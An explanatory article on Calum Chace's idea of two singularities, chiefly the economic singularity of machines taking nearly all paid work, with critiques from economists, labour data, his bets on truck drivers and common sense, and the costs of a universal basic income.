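# Calum Chace's "Two Singularities": Superintelligence and the End of Paid Work

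## What are the two singularities, and where did the idea come from?

Calum Chace (born 1959) is an English writer and speaker on artificial intelligence (AI). Since 2015 he has argued that AI could overturn human life twice. The first change, which he calls the economic singularity, would be the loss of almost all paid work to machines. The later one, which he calls the technological singularity, would be the arrival of a superintelligence, a machine far more intelligent than any human. He thinks either could turn out very well or very badly, and that societies should be planning for both now.

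### Two events, one word

Chace (2015) discussed the two singularities together in *Two Singularities*, an essay published on 3 September 2015 to announce his book *Surviving AI*. He followed common usage in defining the technological singularity as the moment when the first artificial general intelligence (AGI) becomes a superintelligence and changes the planet on a scale and at a speed that "un-augmented humans cannot comprehend". An AGI is a machine that at least equals people in every kind of thinking. The word "un-augmented" leaves open whether people who have altered their own minds could comprehend the change. Chace expected the event in decades rather than years, and quite probably this century.

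He defined the economic singularity more loosely. He thought AI's automation of jobs had barely begun and would happen over the next three decades. He expected even Americans to accept a universal basic income (UBI), a regular state payment to everyone, once most of them were plainly unemployable. He worried about the society that might follow, in which most people lived on handouts while a small minority owned most of the wealth, carried on all the economic activity and felt tempted to separate from everyone else, cognitively as well as physically. (He borrowed the historian Yuval Harari's brutal labels for the two groups, the gods and the useless.) Chace thought capitalism and liberal democracy had served people very well, but doubted they would continue to after automation. He used the word "singularity" because he could not see what should replace these systems or how anyone would make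 the change without turmoil, not because of unemployment alone.

Chace's later definitions of the economic singularity are crisper and differ slightly in meaning. In *The Economic Singularity*, an essay launching the book of that name, Chace (2016) still combined machines able to do anything people do for money "cheaper, faster and better" with a new economy that nobody had begun to sketch. In a Forbes column, Chace (2025) defined it simply as the moment when no jobs remain for the vast majority of humans. *The Economic Singularity discussion paper and questions*, on his website from mid-2026, defines it as the moment when, for every task a person might perform for money, some machine can do it cheaper, better and faster. People would still have plenty of work, such as housework, caring for relatives and hobbies, but no paid jobs unless someone subsidised them.

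A country that lost its jobs but had a well-tested replacement for wages would arguably have escaped the singularity under the 2015 definition, but under the 2026 definition it would have gone through one, though comfortably.

Chace calls both events singularities because in mathematics a singularity is a point where the normal rules stop working. The function 1/x, for example, has a value for every number except zero. In physics the usual example is the centre of a black hole, where the equations of general relativity break down. Around it is the event horizon, a boundary from behind which no signal returns. In his 2015 essay Chace relies on the comparison with the horizon, since the future becomes unknowable, and in his 2025 column he relies on the idea of broken rules. In the economic case, the rule that would break is that most adults can earn an income by working, and much tax and welfare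 policy depends on it.

The horizon fits the economic case less well. People cannot, in principle, foresee what a superintelligence would do, because they cannot think its thoughts. An economic singularity is hard to foresee in the way a revolution is, but people can still think about an economy without jobs. The 2026 paper describes at length a transition to one in 2033 and 2034, down to the conduct of individual company owners. It presents this as one possible scenario and closes with twelve open questions, including whether voters can keep their power when their work is no longer needed for production.

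### The word before Chace

Chace credits the mathematician John von Neumann with first applying "singularity" to human affairs, in the 1950s. The evidence is second-hand. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, the Yale economist William Nordhaus (2015) found only one reference, in a 1958 tribute by the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam. Ulam recalled a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". The passage is about the pace of change in general and does not mention intelligent machines.

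Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist, applied the word "singularity" to superintelligence in a 1983 article for *Omni* magazine. He compared the transition that would follow greater-than-human intelligence to the knotted space-time at the centre of a black hole. His 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* predicted the end of the human era. In his 2025 column, Chace credits the inventor Ray Kurzweil with applying the word to superintelligence, but Vinge did so 22 years before Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). Kurzweil's book made the idea famous and predicted the event for 2045. Vinge held that nobody could see past the event, a view reflected in Chace's definition, while Kurzweil projected his trends beyond it. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky pointed out this tension between Vinge and Kurzweil in 2007.

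Satirists had called the singularity "rapture for nerds", because some enthusiasts seemed to believe that a superintelligence would solve every problem and leave everyone happy. Chace says this made many people wary of the term, and that this changed in 2014, when the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*. By Chace's account, Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Bill Gates read advance copies and spoke publicly about an existential threat. After that, it was harder to mistake the singularity for a promise of salvation. Chace wrote that the term "no longer seems quite so ticklish", and he felt free to apply it to a second event.

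People have since used the term more loosely. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said that "we are now in the singularity", but he described one continuous exponential curve with no decisive tipping point. In October Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the International Monetary Fund that the singularity had begun that year. A singularity with no tipping point hardly fits Chace's definition, which requires a moment when AGI becomes superintelligence.

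### A business career, then the books

Chace came to the subject late, after a long career in business. He studied philosophy, politics and economics at Oxford, graduated in 1981 and spent two years as a BBC journalist. He then worked in marketing, took an MBA at Cranfield, spent fifteen years in strategy consultancy and finished as a commercial director and chief executive. His employers included KPMG and BP. In 2000 he co-wrote two guides to the internet, one for start-ups and one for consumers. He largely retired from business in 2012 to write and speak about AI. His interest in it came from science fiction, which he calls "philosophy in fancy dress".

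Chace's first AI book was a novel, *Pandora's Brain*, a thriller about the first conscious machine, published in 2014 or early 2015 (records differ). *Surviving AI* (2015) reviewed the technology and its dangers for general readers. *The Economic Singularity* followed in July 2016 and focused on jobs. *Artificial Intelligence and the Two Singularities* (2018), from the academic publisher Chapman and Hall/CRC, covered both events in one book. In 2017 he co-founded the Economic Singularity Club, where technologists, academics and writers discuss a future without jobs, and he edited the collection *Stories from 2045* (2019). A second Pandora novel, *Pandora's Oracle*, appeared in 2021, and in 2024 he co-founded Conscium, an AI safety company.

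The 2016 book was first subtitled *Artificial Intelligence and the Death of Capitalism*, and later *Artificial Intelligence and Fully Automated Luxury Capitalism*. "Fully automated luxury capitalism" is Chace's name for an economy in which machines make goods almost free while markets and private ownership remain. The book's argument was less bleak than the original subtitle suggested. In the synopsis, which survives almost word for word on his page for *The Economic Singularity*, Chace claims only that people will "probably" need an entirely new economic system.

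### Did Chace coin "economic singularity"?

Chace wrote in 2025 that he had coined the term a decade earlier. In *Disbelieve accept resist steer simplify or enhance* (2024), David Wood, who chairs the discussion group London Futurists, also credits Chace with coining it. Wood is a sympathetic source, since he endorsed the 2016 book.

Nordhaus's paper, which has the phrase "economic singularity" in its title, is dated 1 September 2015, two days before Chace's essay. The essay summarises the argument for two singularities from Chace's book *Surviving AI*, which has a catalogue date of 29 July, although his author biography gives September. If the July date is right and the book already contained the phrase, Chace used it about a month before Nordhaus. Either way, they most likely coined it independently, because it only adds an adjective to a term already in wide use. Chace has a better claim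 to the meaning than to the phrase, since other writers who linked economics and the singularity were mostly talking about something else.

The economist Robin Hanson had done so in 2008, in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*. Hanson defines a singularity as a sudden jump in the rate of growth, and by that definition there have been at least two. By his figures, the hunter-gatherer population doubled about every 250,000 years. Farming communities doubled roughly every 900 years, some 250 times as fast, and the industrial world economy doubles about every 15 years, about 60 times as fast again. Another jump of that size would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months. The article gives "a week to a month", which does not match its own ratios. Hanson thought the trigger would be machines able to do most mental work as well as people, probably by running copies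 of human brains.

Hanson's article also covers mass unemployment. He wrote that if machines took over every kind of task, wages would fall too low for most people to live on, although a small share of the new wealth would be enough to support them comfortably. Hanson treats this as one possible side effect of a singularity, while Chace calls it a singularity in its own right.

Nordhaus also uses "Singularity" to refer to growth, specifically the hypothesis that computing and AI will cross some boundary after which economic growth accelerates sharply. Falling computer costs cannot cause this alone, because "the economy does not run on bits alone". Suppose that people buy two goods: information, which producers learn to make more cheaply every year, and handicrafts, which they do not. Growth then depends on the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how readily buyers switch towards whatever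 has become relatively cheaper. If the elasticity is below one, handicrafts take a growing share of spending and growth in total consumption falls towards the slow rate of the handicraft sector, whereas above one, spending moves to information and growth rises towards that sector's faster rate. A similar condition applies to production, where firms would have to be able to replace labour, energy and materials with information. Nordhaus applied several tests to recent American data and concluded that the Singularity was not near.

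Nordhaus does describe humans becoming economically superfluous, but only once computers reach superintelligence, whereas Chace puts the end of paid work well before that. Chace's singularity could also happen without Nordhaus's, if machines undercut human workers in every job while shortages of energy or land held growth to an ordinary pace.

The American journalist Steven Hill used the phrase "Economic Singularity" within weeks of Chace, but to describe a different fear. In *Raw Deal*, released on 20 October 2015 according to Kirkus Reviews, Hill attacks companies that turn full-time jobs into freelance contracts. The San Francisco Chronicle's review, reprinted on Hill's page *Praise for Raw Deal*, describes his Economic Singularity as a tipping point at which wealth has become so concentrated that the economy implodes, since the 99 percent cannot afford what the 1 percent has to sell.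 Robots could hasten such a collapse, but it could also happen with nearly everyone still in work and badly paid.

The Chinese labour economist Cai Fang (2026) uses "singularity" to mean the arrival of AGI in the introduction to his book *New Trends in China's Employment*. Cai argues that before AGI, automation creates some jobs as it destroys others and rewards the highly skilled. After AGI, he argues, machines tend to replace all human jobs, and differences in workers' skills stop mattering. Cai defines his singularity by a technical change, but the world he describes after it is close to Chace's economic singularity and has little in common with Hill's collapse of demand.

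The growth meaning has meanwhile spread among economists. Rostislav Kapeliushnikov (2025), in a Russian paper on AI and the problem of singularity in economics, reports that the topic has become important in research on growth. A variant has appeared in finance, where Chen (2026), in *Hedging the Singularity*, models investors who buy AI shares as insurance against a singularity that displaces their own consumption. In an economics paper, therefore, "singularity" does not necessarily mean the end of jobs.

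### How the books went down

The general press was mainly interested in Chace's views on work and inequality. In November 2015, the Guardian ran an article by Charles Arthur with a headline about humanity splitting into a handful of gods and everyone else, close to the image Chace had taken from Harari two months earlier. In October 2016, the New Statesman ran a headline calling for schools to prepare pupils for a "work-free world" instead of teaching them to rival robots. John Thornhill of the Financial Times made a podcast with Chace about a world without work in December 2017, and returned to the need to prepare in a January 2019 column.

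The praise on Chace's own page for the 2016 book deserves less weight, because authors and publishers select endorsements. The endorsers include the longevity researcher Aubrey de Grey, the former BBC economics correspondent Hugh Pym and Ben Medlock, a co-founder of the keyboard company SwiftKey. Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, was more guarded than most. He thought it important that people write such books, though not "because the future will necessarily happen exactly in the way described".

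Ordinary readers have mostly liked Chace's *The Economic Singularity* (2016). On Goodreads, about two thirds of some 600 ratings give it four or five stars, and several reviewers recommend it as a primer. Atila Iamarino placed it between two better-known books, Cathy O'Neil's *Weapons of Math Destruction*, on harms that algorithms already do, and Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, on a much more distant future. Richard Leis, who already accepted the premise, objected that Chace spends the first 60 percent of the book arguing for it and that the solutions at the end are brief and unsatisfying. Another reader, Lindsay, found the predictions plausible but too fast. She pointed out in May 2018 that self-driving cars, which Chace had expected to be the public's wake-up call, were still not a practical option for anyone.

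The blogger Callan reached a similar verdict on *Surviving AI* in *Surviving AI, by Calum Chase* (the misspelling is the blog's). Callan found it sober, balanced and much easier to read than Bostrom, but learned little from it and would recommend James Barrat's livelier *Our Final Invention* to beginners instead. Callan most liked how clearly Chace set out the uncertainty surrounding almost every part of the subject. Hanson, whom *The Economic Singularity* names fifteen times, reviewed that book more harshly in *On Economic Singularity*, complaining that its main evidence was a run of impressive recent advances in AI.

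## Why does Chace expect machines to take almost all paid work?

In *The Economic Singularity* (2016), Chace argues from three premises, which Hanson quotes in his review. The first is that machines can be made to do the mental and manual tasks that make up people's jobs. The second is that machines are approaching or overtaking the human ability to take in, process and pass on information, whether as images or as ordinary language. The third is that machine intelligence is improving exponentially, at a rate that may slow a little but will stay very fast. Chace claims only that anyone who accepts all three must accept that mass unemployment within a few decades is possible.

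Chace thinks machines will probably take almost all paid work because he believes most jobs consist of processing information. In *Economists can be surprisingly dangerous*, an essay apparently from late 2016, he writes that most people at work take in information, process it and pass it on, which machines are learning to do. That describes an insurance office better than a hospital ward. The economist Anton Korinek, who takes the prospect of AI replacing labour seriously, says in Spencer Greenberg's podcast episode *What impact will AI have on jobs and the economy?* (2026) that purely cognitive work makes up only 10 to 20% of the economy. The rest needs at least some physical activity, so replacing it would also require robots. Chace did expect robots to take on physical work, and he found it hard to see how people would still be doing most manual jobs in factories and warehouses a couple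 of decades after 2016.

### His replies to the economists

Chace accepts the history that economists usually cite against this prediction, in which automation makes goods cheaper, buyers have money left to spend on other things, and new jobs appear. But he says most earlier automation replaced muscle, and people could move to work that used their minds. Horses had only their muscle, so they had no other work to move to. In his 2025 column, Chace counts 22 million working horses in America in 1915, the year of "peak horse", and two million horses there today. (His earlier essay gives 25 million on farms in 1900 and none now.) Machines are now replacing mental work, and he sees no third kind of ability for people to fall back on.

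Economists also accuse pessimists of the lump of labour fallacy, the mistaken belief that an economy has a fixed amount of work. Chace agrees that this belief is wrong. He says the economy will grow and new jobs will appear, but nothing guarantees that people will do them.

People often cite creativity and empathy as exceptions to what machines can do. Chace replied in 2016 that few people are very creative at work, and that creativity means combining ideas in a new way, which does not require consciousness. He gave the example of a DeepMind program that taught itself Atari games and found a new way to win. He conceded that machines have no empathy and probably will not unless a conscious AGI arrives, but said they can fake it. Patients, for example, have become fond of Paro, a robotic baby seal. This answers the objection for customers who want to feel understood, but not for those who want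 another person to understand them.

### How fast is exponential?

Chace's three premises contain no dates, so Hanson asks why all three could not have been true for centuries, with centuries still to go. Technology has been "approaching" full automation for a long time, slowly but exponentially. Hanson adds that exponential progress is compatible with a fairly constant rate of job loss. For example, if jobs were spread evenly along a scale on which each step needs a machine twice as powerful as the step before, each doubling of power would automate the same number of jobs.

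In a later exchange, *Chace on Age of Em*, Hanson says he does not dismiss self-driving cars and the other new technologies on Chace's list. He thinks changes of similar size have happened before without massive job loss.

A reader commenting on Hanson's review put the problem with the third premise more simply by pointing out that American share prices have grown exponentially for over a century, but at less than 10% a year. Predicting a date from exponential growth requires knowing the doubling time and how much improvement is still needed. Suppose machines must become 1,000 times better before they can do most jobs. That takes about ten doublings (2¹⁰ = 1,024), which would take 15 years if each took 18 months, but 100 years if each took ten years.

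In his essay on economists, Chace says machines get twice as good "every eighteen months or so" because of Moore's Law, the long-running trend for computer chips to become more powerful. But a chip with twice the power is not twice as good at nursing or law, and Chace did not estimate how much machines must improve to do such jobs. By 2025 he was describing progress as faster than exponential, because better algorithms were compounding the gains from chips. Faster progress would close any given gap sooner, but he still did not say how large the gap is.

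### Do economies keep inventing new jobs?

In 2016 Chace also denied that economies keep creating new kinds of work. Citing an unnamed analysis of US labour statistics, Chace wrote that 80% of current job categories, and the jobs of 90% of working Americans, existed in 1900.

The MIT economist David Autor and his colleagues reached a very different result. They studied eighty years of census data and found that most American workers are in occupations that became widespread only after 1940, as Dizikes (2024) reports in *How Innovations Reshape the American Workforce*. Tawil (2026) puts the share at 60% of jobs in 2018 in the Carnegie Endowment paper *The AI Labor Debate*. Nearly any job that was new after 1940 was also new after 1900, so by Autor's count no more than about 40% of American workers can be in jobs that existed in 1900.

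Most of the difference comes from how finely jobs are classified. Autor's team looked for new job titles, while Chace's figures refer to categories. An electrician who fits solar panels has a new job if the list includes solar installers, but an old one if it has only "electrician". Even the Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026), sorts all American work into only about 830 occupations.

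Broad job categories can also hide large changes in employment. In *Occupational changes during the 20th century*, Wyatt and Hecker (2006) traced American job groups from 1910 to 2000. Professional, managerial, clerical, sales and service workers, excluding servants in private homes, rose from a quarter of total employment to three quarters, though all of these groups already existed in 1910. So even if Chace's 90% figure is correct, it may be poor evidence that economies fail to provide work for displaced people. His 2025 argument is better because he accepts that new jobs will appear and no longer needs the figure.

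### Would it still pay to hire a person?

Comparative advantage is another reason economists have to expect human work to survive, even if machines become better at everything. The principle is that a less productive worker can still gain by specialising in the task where their disadvantage is smallest.

Suppose a machine can write 100 reports or cook 50 meals in an hour, while a person can write one report or cook five meals. The machine is 100 times as fast at reports but only ten times as fast at meals, so the person should cook. The person's earnings depend on the value of an hour of machine time.

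| | Machine time costs $1 an hour | Machine time is worth $100 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a report | 1 cent | $1 |
| Price of a meal | 2 cents | $2 |
| Person's hourly earnings from reports | 1 cent | $1 |
| Person's hourly earnings from meals | 10 cents | $10 |

In the first column, anyone can rent another machine for a dollar an hour, so competition drives the price of a meal down to 2 cents. In the second, machines are scarce and reports sell for $1 each. Using a machine to cook for an hour now means giving up $100 worth of reports, so a machine-made meal costs $2 and the person earns $10 an hour. In both cases, the person earns a tenth of what an hour of machine time is worth, because a machine could do an hour of their work in a tenth of an hour.

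The person's 10 cents and the $10 each buy five meals or ten reports. The low wage is a problem because people also need things that do not get cheaper along with machine time, such as land for housing and the ingredients in real meals. Comparative advantage therefore guarantees that a person can earn something, but not that they can live on it. Horses could still pull carts in 1930, but in most places the work no longer covered their keep. The economic singularity is likewise best understood as the point where most people's best available wage falls below what they need to live on.

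Recent economic models give a more general version of this result. In Pascual Restrepo's *We Won't Be Missed* (2025), AGI can do all valuable work using computing power, and wages settle at the cost of the computing power needed to replace a worker. Labour's share of income falls towards zero as computing power expands. Korinek told Greenberg that labour now receives about two thirds of what the economy produces. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Korinek and Donghyun Suh describe a race between automation and the accumulation of capital. Wages can keep rising if there are always enough tasks too complex for machines, but they collapse if machines eventually learn to do every task that people can do. They can fall earlier if automation outpaces investment.

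These models also leave out much of the difficulty of changing jobs. Tawil points out that displaced workers may find it hard to move into the physical and social work where people keep an advantage. In the early nineteenth century, the wages and number of hand-weavers fell sharply after the mechanised loom spread, although the industrial economy later employed far more people than before.

### From driverless trucks to an avalanche

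Chace originally expected the job losses to begin with drivers. The summary of his 2016 book calls self-driving cars the probable "canary in the coal mine", and *auto cars assemble*, an essay from about the same time, predicted that they would cause the first great wave of unemployment due to machine intelligence. He counted 3.5 million American truck drivers, 650,000 bus drivers and 230,000 taxi drivers, and wrote that by 2030 most would have either found a new profession or joined the long-term unemployed. In *Don't panic*, written after the 2016 US election, he expected the public to panic within about a decade, because everyone would know a former driver and could see the machine that had replaced them.

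*Betting against techno-unemployment* (Lemire, 2017) records a bet on part of this prediction between Chace and the computer scientist Daniel Lemire, who each staked $100, with the winnings going to charity. Chace wins if the official number of American tractor-trailer drivers, then about 1.7 million, drops below 250,000 in any year up to and including 2030. Lemire thought that regulation and practical difficulties with deployment would slow automation, and that an ageing population would leave too few drivers anyway. He also thought an occupation could shrink a lot without a crisis, as people retired or moved into other work. For example, American newspapers went from half a million workers in 1990 to 180,000 in 2016, while internet publishing added about 200,000 jobs.

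Chace will almost certainly lose. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Heavy and Tractor-trailer Truck Drivers* lists 2.2 million such jobs in 2024 and projects 4% growth by 2034. That count includes the self-employed, so it may not match Lemire's exactly. The number would have to shrink by about 30% every year from 2024 to fall below 250,000 by 2030.

Chace's 2025 column describes driving as just one of several jobs that machines can fully do in some settings. He now rejects the idea that unemployment will climb gradually as one profession after another falls, which he calls an example of the lump of labour fallacy. He argues that as long as there are paid jobs machines can't do, growing demand will create enough of them for almost everyone, though people will have to change jobs faster and faster. Once machines learn to do the last of those jobs, he expects an "avalanche" to take society from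 full employment to full unemployment much faster than people imagine. The leaders of the big AI companies have suggested this could happen before 2030. Chace thinks that is too soon, because human inertia slows adoption, and calls 2040 "a very reasonable possibility". The mid-2026 discussion paper on his website leans towards the 2030s.

The later account fits the truck-driver figures much better, but it depends on two assumptions. First, the remaining human work must be plentiful enough, and easy enough to learn, to absorb everyone whom machines displace. If millions of former office workers compete for care jobs, employment could stay high, and the first sign of trouble would be falling wages. Second, machines must take over the last human jobs at nearly the same time. That is plausible if all those jobs require the same ability that machines lack. But if plumbers keep their jobs because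 robots are clumsy, doctors because of licensing laws, and therapists because of customers' preferences, those jobs will be automated at different times, or some will not be automated at all.

### The bet on common sense

Chace argues in the mid-2026 discussion paper that AI is not yet taking over whole jobs at scale mainly because it lacks one ability, understanding the world around it, which he equates with common sense. Ten years earlier, he had bet that machines would have common sense by now.

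Chace's 2016 book quoted the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who said in May 2015 that he expected machines to show common sense within a decade. Hanson offered 50-to-1 odds against "full human level common sense AI" in that time, and Chace accepted. By Chace's account in *common-sense, Einstein*, he would pay Hanson $100 if machines lacked common sense on 23 July 2026, and Hanson would pay him $5,000 if they had it. At those odds, the bet favored Chace if he thought the chance was better than about 2%. They agreed that David Wood of London Futurists would be the judge.

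Chace and Hanson chose a judge to avoid negotiating a definition of common sense, and they seem to have had different ones in mind. Chace described it as a mental model of the world good enough to predict the results of an action. He borrowed an example from Murray Shanahan of Imperial College: if someone throws a chair from a stage into the audience, people will raise their hands to protect themselves and some will be upset. Today's language models can explain this easily. Hanson's phrase, "full human level", sets a much higher standard. Lemire, in *Common sense in artificial intelligence… by 2026?*, sided with Chace at these odds and suggested a practical test. Within minutes, and without thousands of practice games, a program should be able to play an unfamiliar video game at least as well as a five-year-old.

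As of early December 2026, Wood does not seem to have published a verdict, and neither Chace nor Hanson seems to have announced one. The discussion paper on Chace's site reads like a concession. But a judge who used the definition in Chace's 2016 book could reasonably have decided in his favor.

### What the job figures show

Low unemployment today is not evidence against Chace's later theory, because he and his critics both expect it for now. The discussion paper acknowledges that no data support his thesis yet, and compares this to the lack of data on international air travel in 1908. But parts of the theory can be tested before 2040. It would be evidence against the theory if AI improved rapidly and workers did not change occupations any faster. A long, gradual rise in joblessness would refute his prediction of a sudden avalanche of job losses, but not his prediction that paid work will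 end. The strongest evidence against Chace would be if machines had common sense and could do nearly every job more cheaply than people, yet most adults kept earning a living for years.

American employment is still high. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *The Employment Situation* (2026), put unemployment at 4.0% in November 2026, down from 4.5% a year earlier, and average hourly pay rose by 3.0% over the year. Although there were about 900,000 fewer unemployed people, the number of people in work also fell slightly. The participation rate, the share of people aged 16 and over who have a job or are looking for one, fell from 62.5% to 61.8%, with little net change since January. Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when economists had expected them to add 86,000. The economist Dean Baker told Xinhua, in *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026), that job growth had averaged 47,000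 over three months. He said that, by most estimates, this is enough to keep unemployment from rising when net immigration is near zero. None of this looks like a sudden mass loss of jobs, and slow hiring has causes besides AI.

Researchers have found more worrying signs among young workers. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen compared Americans in jobs where AI can do much of the work with those in less exposed jobs. In the November 2025 version of their study, which Tawil cites, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations had fallen 16% relative to the rest since late 2022. Older workers saw no such fall. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) also reports less alarming results. Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar decline among young Danes, but it was unrelated to whether their employers had adopted generative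 AI. Davis found that employment in highly exposed American sectors had lagged since late 2022, but wages there had not fallen. Gimbel and colleagues found the mix of occupations broadly stable, which fits poorly with Chace's prediction of ever-faster job changes.

Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI professionals, 38 forecasters with excellent records and 401 members of the public. Chace's discussion paper cites the survey for a forecast that labour force participation will fall permanently by 13% by 2050. That is nearly double the fall in the economists' main forecast, where the median drops 7%, from 62.6% in January 2025 to 58.3% in 2050, partly because the population is ageing. Chace's figure is close to the economists' median forecast for the survey's "rapid" scenario, in which AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks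 by 2030. In that scenario, participation falls 12%, to 55.0%. The economists gave the scenario a 14% chance, and Karger and colleagues attribute only about half of the fall to AI.

The rapid forecast is still the most relevant to Chace's argument, because it shares most of his assumptions. The survey counted an ability as achieved only if AI could match people on both cost and reliability. Even so, the median economist expected more than half of adults to be working or looking for work twenty years later, and care and service jobs to grow from 46% to 57% of the labour force. The economists pointed to electricity, cars and personal computers, which all took decades to change the economy. Karger and colleagues found that experts' disagreement about the long run came more from differing views on what highly capable AI would do to the economy than from differing views on how soon it would arrive.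 The economists were also uncertain, and their pooled forecasts for the rapid scenario give roughly a one-in-seven chance that labour force participation will be below 45% in 2050.

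## How would people get an income, and who would own the machines?

Once machines do nearly all the paid work, the income from that work goes to the machines' owners, and everyone else needs some way to get a share of it. Since 2015 Chace has held that a universal basic income is only part of the answer, though his view of what it lacks has changed.

### What a basic income leaves unsolved

In 2015 Chace worried mostly about ownership, and about the split between Harari's "gods" and "useless". He told Sophie Roell, in *The best books on Artificial Intelligence*, that he feared a new kind of inequality, because the owners of AI would be the first to get technologies that improve minds and bodies, and might "quickly become a different species". He did not think existing inequality was people's biggest problem.

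A regular payment would feed people who don't own the machines, but it wouldn't make them owners. The blog essay *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* relays an argument that the wealth gap could become permanent. If AI did all the work, including starting businesses, nobody could get rich through a job or a company. Everyone would have equally good AI investment advice, so everyone's savings would grow at the same rate. A person with $10 million would stay a thousand times as rich as a person with $10,000, and a person with no savings would still have none.

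Chace's later objections, in his 2025 column, are about the payment itself. He says a uniform payment is a poor idea because a single mother with a disabled child needs more than a young person starting out, and that an economy rich enough to do without human workers should give people much more than a basic income. These objections are easier to meet, because a state can add disability and child benefits to a uniform payment and raise the payment as the economy grows. Chace discussed a "universal generous income" in *From Peak Horse to Peak Human*, a July 2025 podcast episode from the Future of Life Institute, but even a generous payment would not change who owns the machines.

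The 2016 book treats UBI as necessary and then turns to how people would find meaning and how society would hold together. Its evidence includes a trial in Dauphin, a Canadian town of about 10,000 people, where the government guaranteed families a minimum income in the 1970s. According to one reader's summary of the book on Goodreads, only teenagers and mothers of newborns stopped working. Another reader, Lindsay, objected that people in such trials still had jobs and knew the payments would end. The trial is also weak evidence about cost, since a state can easily support one town with taxes from all the others.

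The book describes several possible futures. In one, people keep working in partnership with machines, as "centaurs". In another, the machines' owners break away from everyone else. In a third, the "Star Trek economy", energy is practically free and machines make whatever people ask for, so nobody needs money. Chace's recommendations are less developed. He mostly suggests monitoring events and preparing, and he leaves much of the task to the young. One concrete idea, which Hanson quotes in his review, is to let people bet on when machines will take particular jobs, because forecasters are more careful when their own money is at stake. *Artificial Intelligence and the Two Singularities* (Chace, 2018) follows a chapter on four scenarios with a "Protopian Un-forecast", using the writer Kevin Kelly's word "protopia" for a world that is good and gets a little better every day.

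### Fully automated luxury capitalism

By 2025 Chace had a more definite proposal. He argues that human labour is the largest cost in most goods and services, and that automation will remove it. He also expects the large cost of energy to fall towards zero as solar power replaces fossil fuels, and AI to make every production process more efficient. Goods would then become almost free, as music did with Spotify, and he wants a "Clothify" and a "Constructify" to do the same for clothes and buildings. The state could then give everyone a good life without taxing the owners of the machines unbearably. Chace does not think private ownership has to last for ever, and he hopes that people will eventually find something better than oligarchy.

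Copying a song costs almost nothing, but a house is harder to make cheap because it needs a plot of land. Suppose the price of a $400,000 house covers $200,000 of labour, $100,000 of materials and $100,000 of land. Free labour would halve the price. Robots in mines and factories could also make the materials much cheaper, but the land would cost as much as before, and possibly more, because buyers would have more money left to bid for it.

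Chace's argument also requires prices to fall almost to zero while the machines' owners remain rich enough to support everyone. Competition can force firms to pass their savings on to customers, but that leaves less profit to tax. In the 2026 discussion paper, the AI companies compete fiercely and still make astonishing profits. This could happen if the companies owned something scarce, such as chips or power stations, but then the things people buy would not be almost free.

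The name is a reply to "fully automated luxury communism", a slogan that Aaron Bastani, a co-founder of the British outlet Novara Media, turned into a book in 2019. Bastani's technical forecast is close to Chace's. According to New Socialist's *FALC and its Discontents*, he holds that communism was impossible before AI, gene editing and cheap renewable energy, which could end the need to ration resources. Bastani wants to replace capitalism but keep its technical progress, and his overriding concern is climate breakdown (Dale 2019, *Climate, communism and the Age of Affluence?*). Luxury communists want everyone to share equally in the gains from automation, whereas Chace would leave the machines in private hands and tax the proceeds.

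Neither system can make everything plentiful. *Fully automated luxury communism*, a critique on the anarchist site libcom, objects that Bastani's camp ignores real limits on automation and consumption. Chace raised a similar problem with Roell in 2015, asking who would get the beachfront properties and the Aston Martins. Robots can build more Aston Martins, although some buyers want one because few people have it, and beaches are harder to make. Pueyo argues in *AI* that prices would still be needed. If everyone wants a second home by the sea, they bid up the price, which signals to AIs that it is worth building more coast.

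This favours Chace's version over Bastani's, since a price lets people decide whether a sea view is worth giving up other things. But pricing is fair only if people start with similar incomes. If most people live on the same state payment and a few own the machines, the owners will get the beaches. And if food and clothes cost almost nothing, people will have little to spend their money on besides land, and much of a generous income could go to landowners.

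### Could a country afford it?

The cost of a UBI as a share of the economy is the payment divided by GDP per person. The United States has about 340 million people and a GDP of about $31 trillion, or roughly $90,000 per person. Paying everyone $1,500 a month ($18,000 a year) would cost about $6.1 trillion a year, or 20% of GDP. That is more than the federal government now collects in taxes, yet the payment would barely lift a person living alone above the official poverty line. A payment of $45,000 a year would take half of GDP.

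*Rethinking taxation for the age of AI* gives a lower cost for a UBI of $1,500 a month, about $3.8 trillion a year. That would cover only about 211 million people, fewer than the number of American adults. It also estimates that if unemployment halved tax revenue, the government would be $1.35 trillion short. That figure seems to be based on spending all the remaining revenue on the UBI, with nothing for defence, healthcare or interest on the debt.

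These are gross costs. Today a government could cancel some existing benefits and recover part of the payment by taxing people with good wages. After an economic singularity, few people would have wages, so nearly all the money would have to come from the owners of machines and land.

The British economist John Kay objected that a basic income is either unacceptably low or unacceptably expensive. In his discussion paper, Chace agrees that this is true today but argues that the dilemma disappears once goods cost very little. The arithmetic partly supports this. If American output per person tripled and prices stayed the same, the $45,000 payment would fall from half of GDP to a sixth. Chace's argument therefore depends on growth, and job losses could come before it.

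Tax revenue may also fail to keep up with growth. In an average OECD country, personal income taxes and social security contributions supply about half of government revenue, and much of that comes from wages. Windfall Trust's *When AI Grows the Economy but Shrinks the Tax Base* simulates six scenarios for such a country. Over ten years, total tax revenue ranges from roughly flat to 15% lower, before counting the cost of supporting displaced workers. One reason is that gains that reach consumers as lower prices or free services never become taxable income. The cheap goods that are supposed to reduce the burden on owners would therefore also reduce what the state can tax.

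Chace finds some encouragement in the Covid pandemic, when governments paid millions of people to stay at home. The discussion paper calls this the largest experiment ever in something like UBI, and a success, because the roughly 15 million excess deaths came from the disease, not starvation. It also says the payments were ruinously expensive and governments could not have sustained them much longer.

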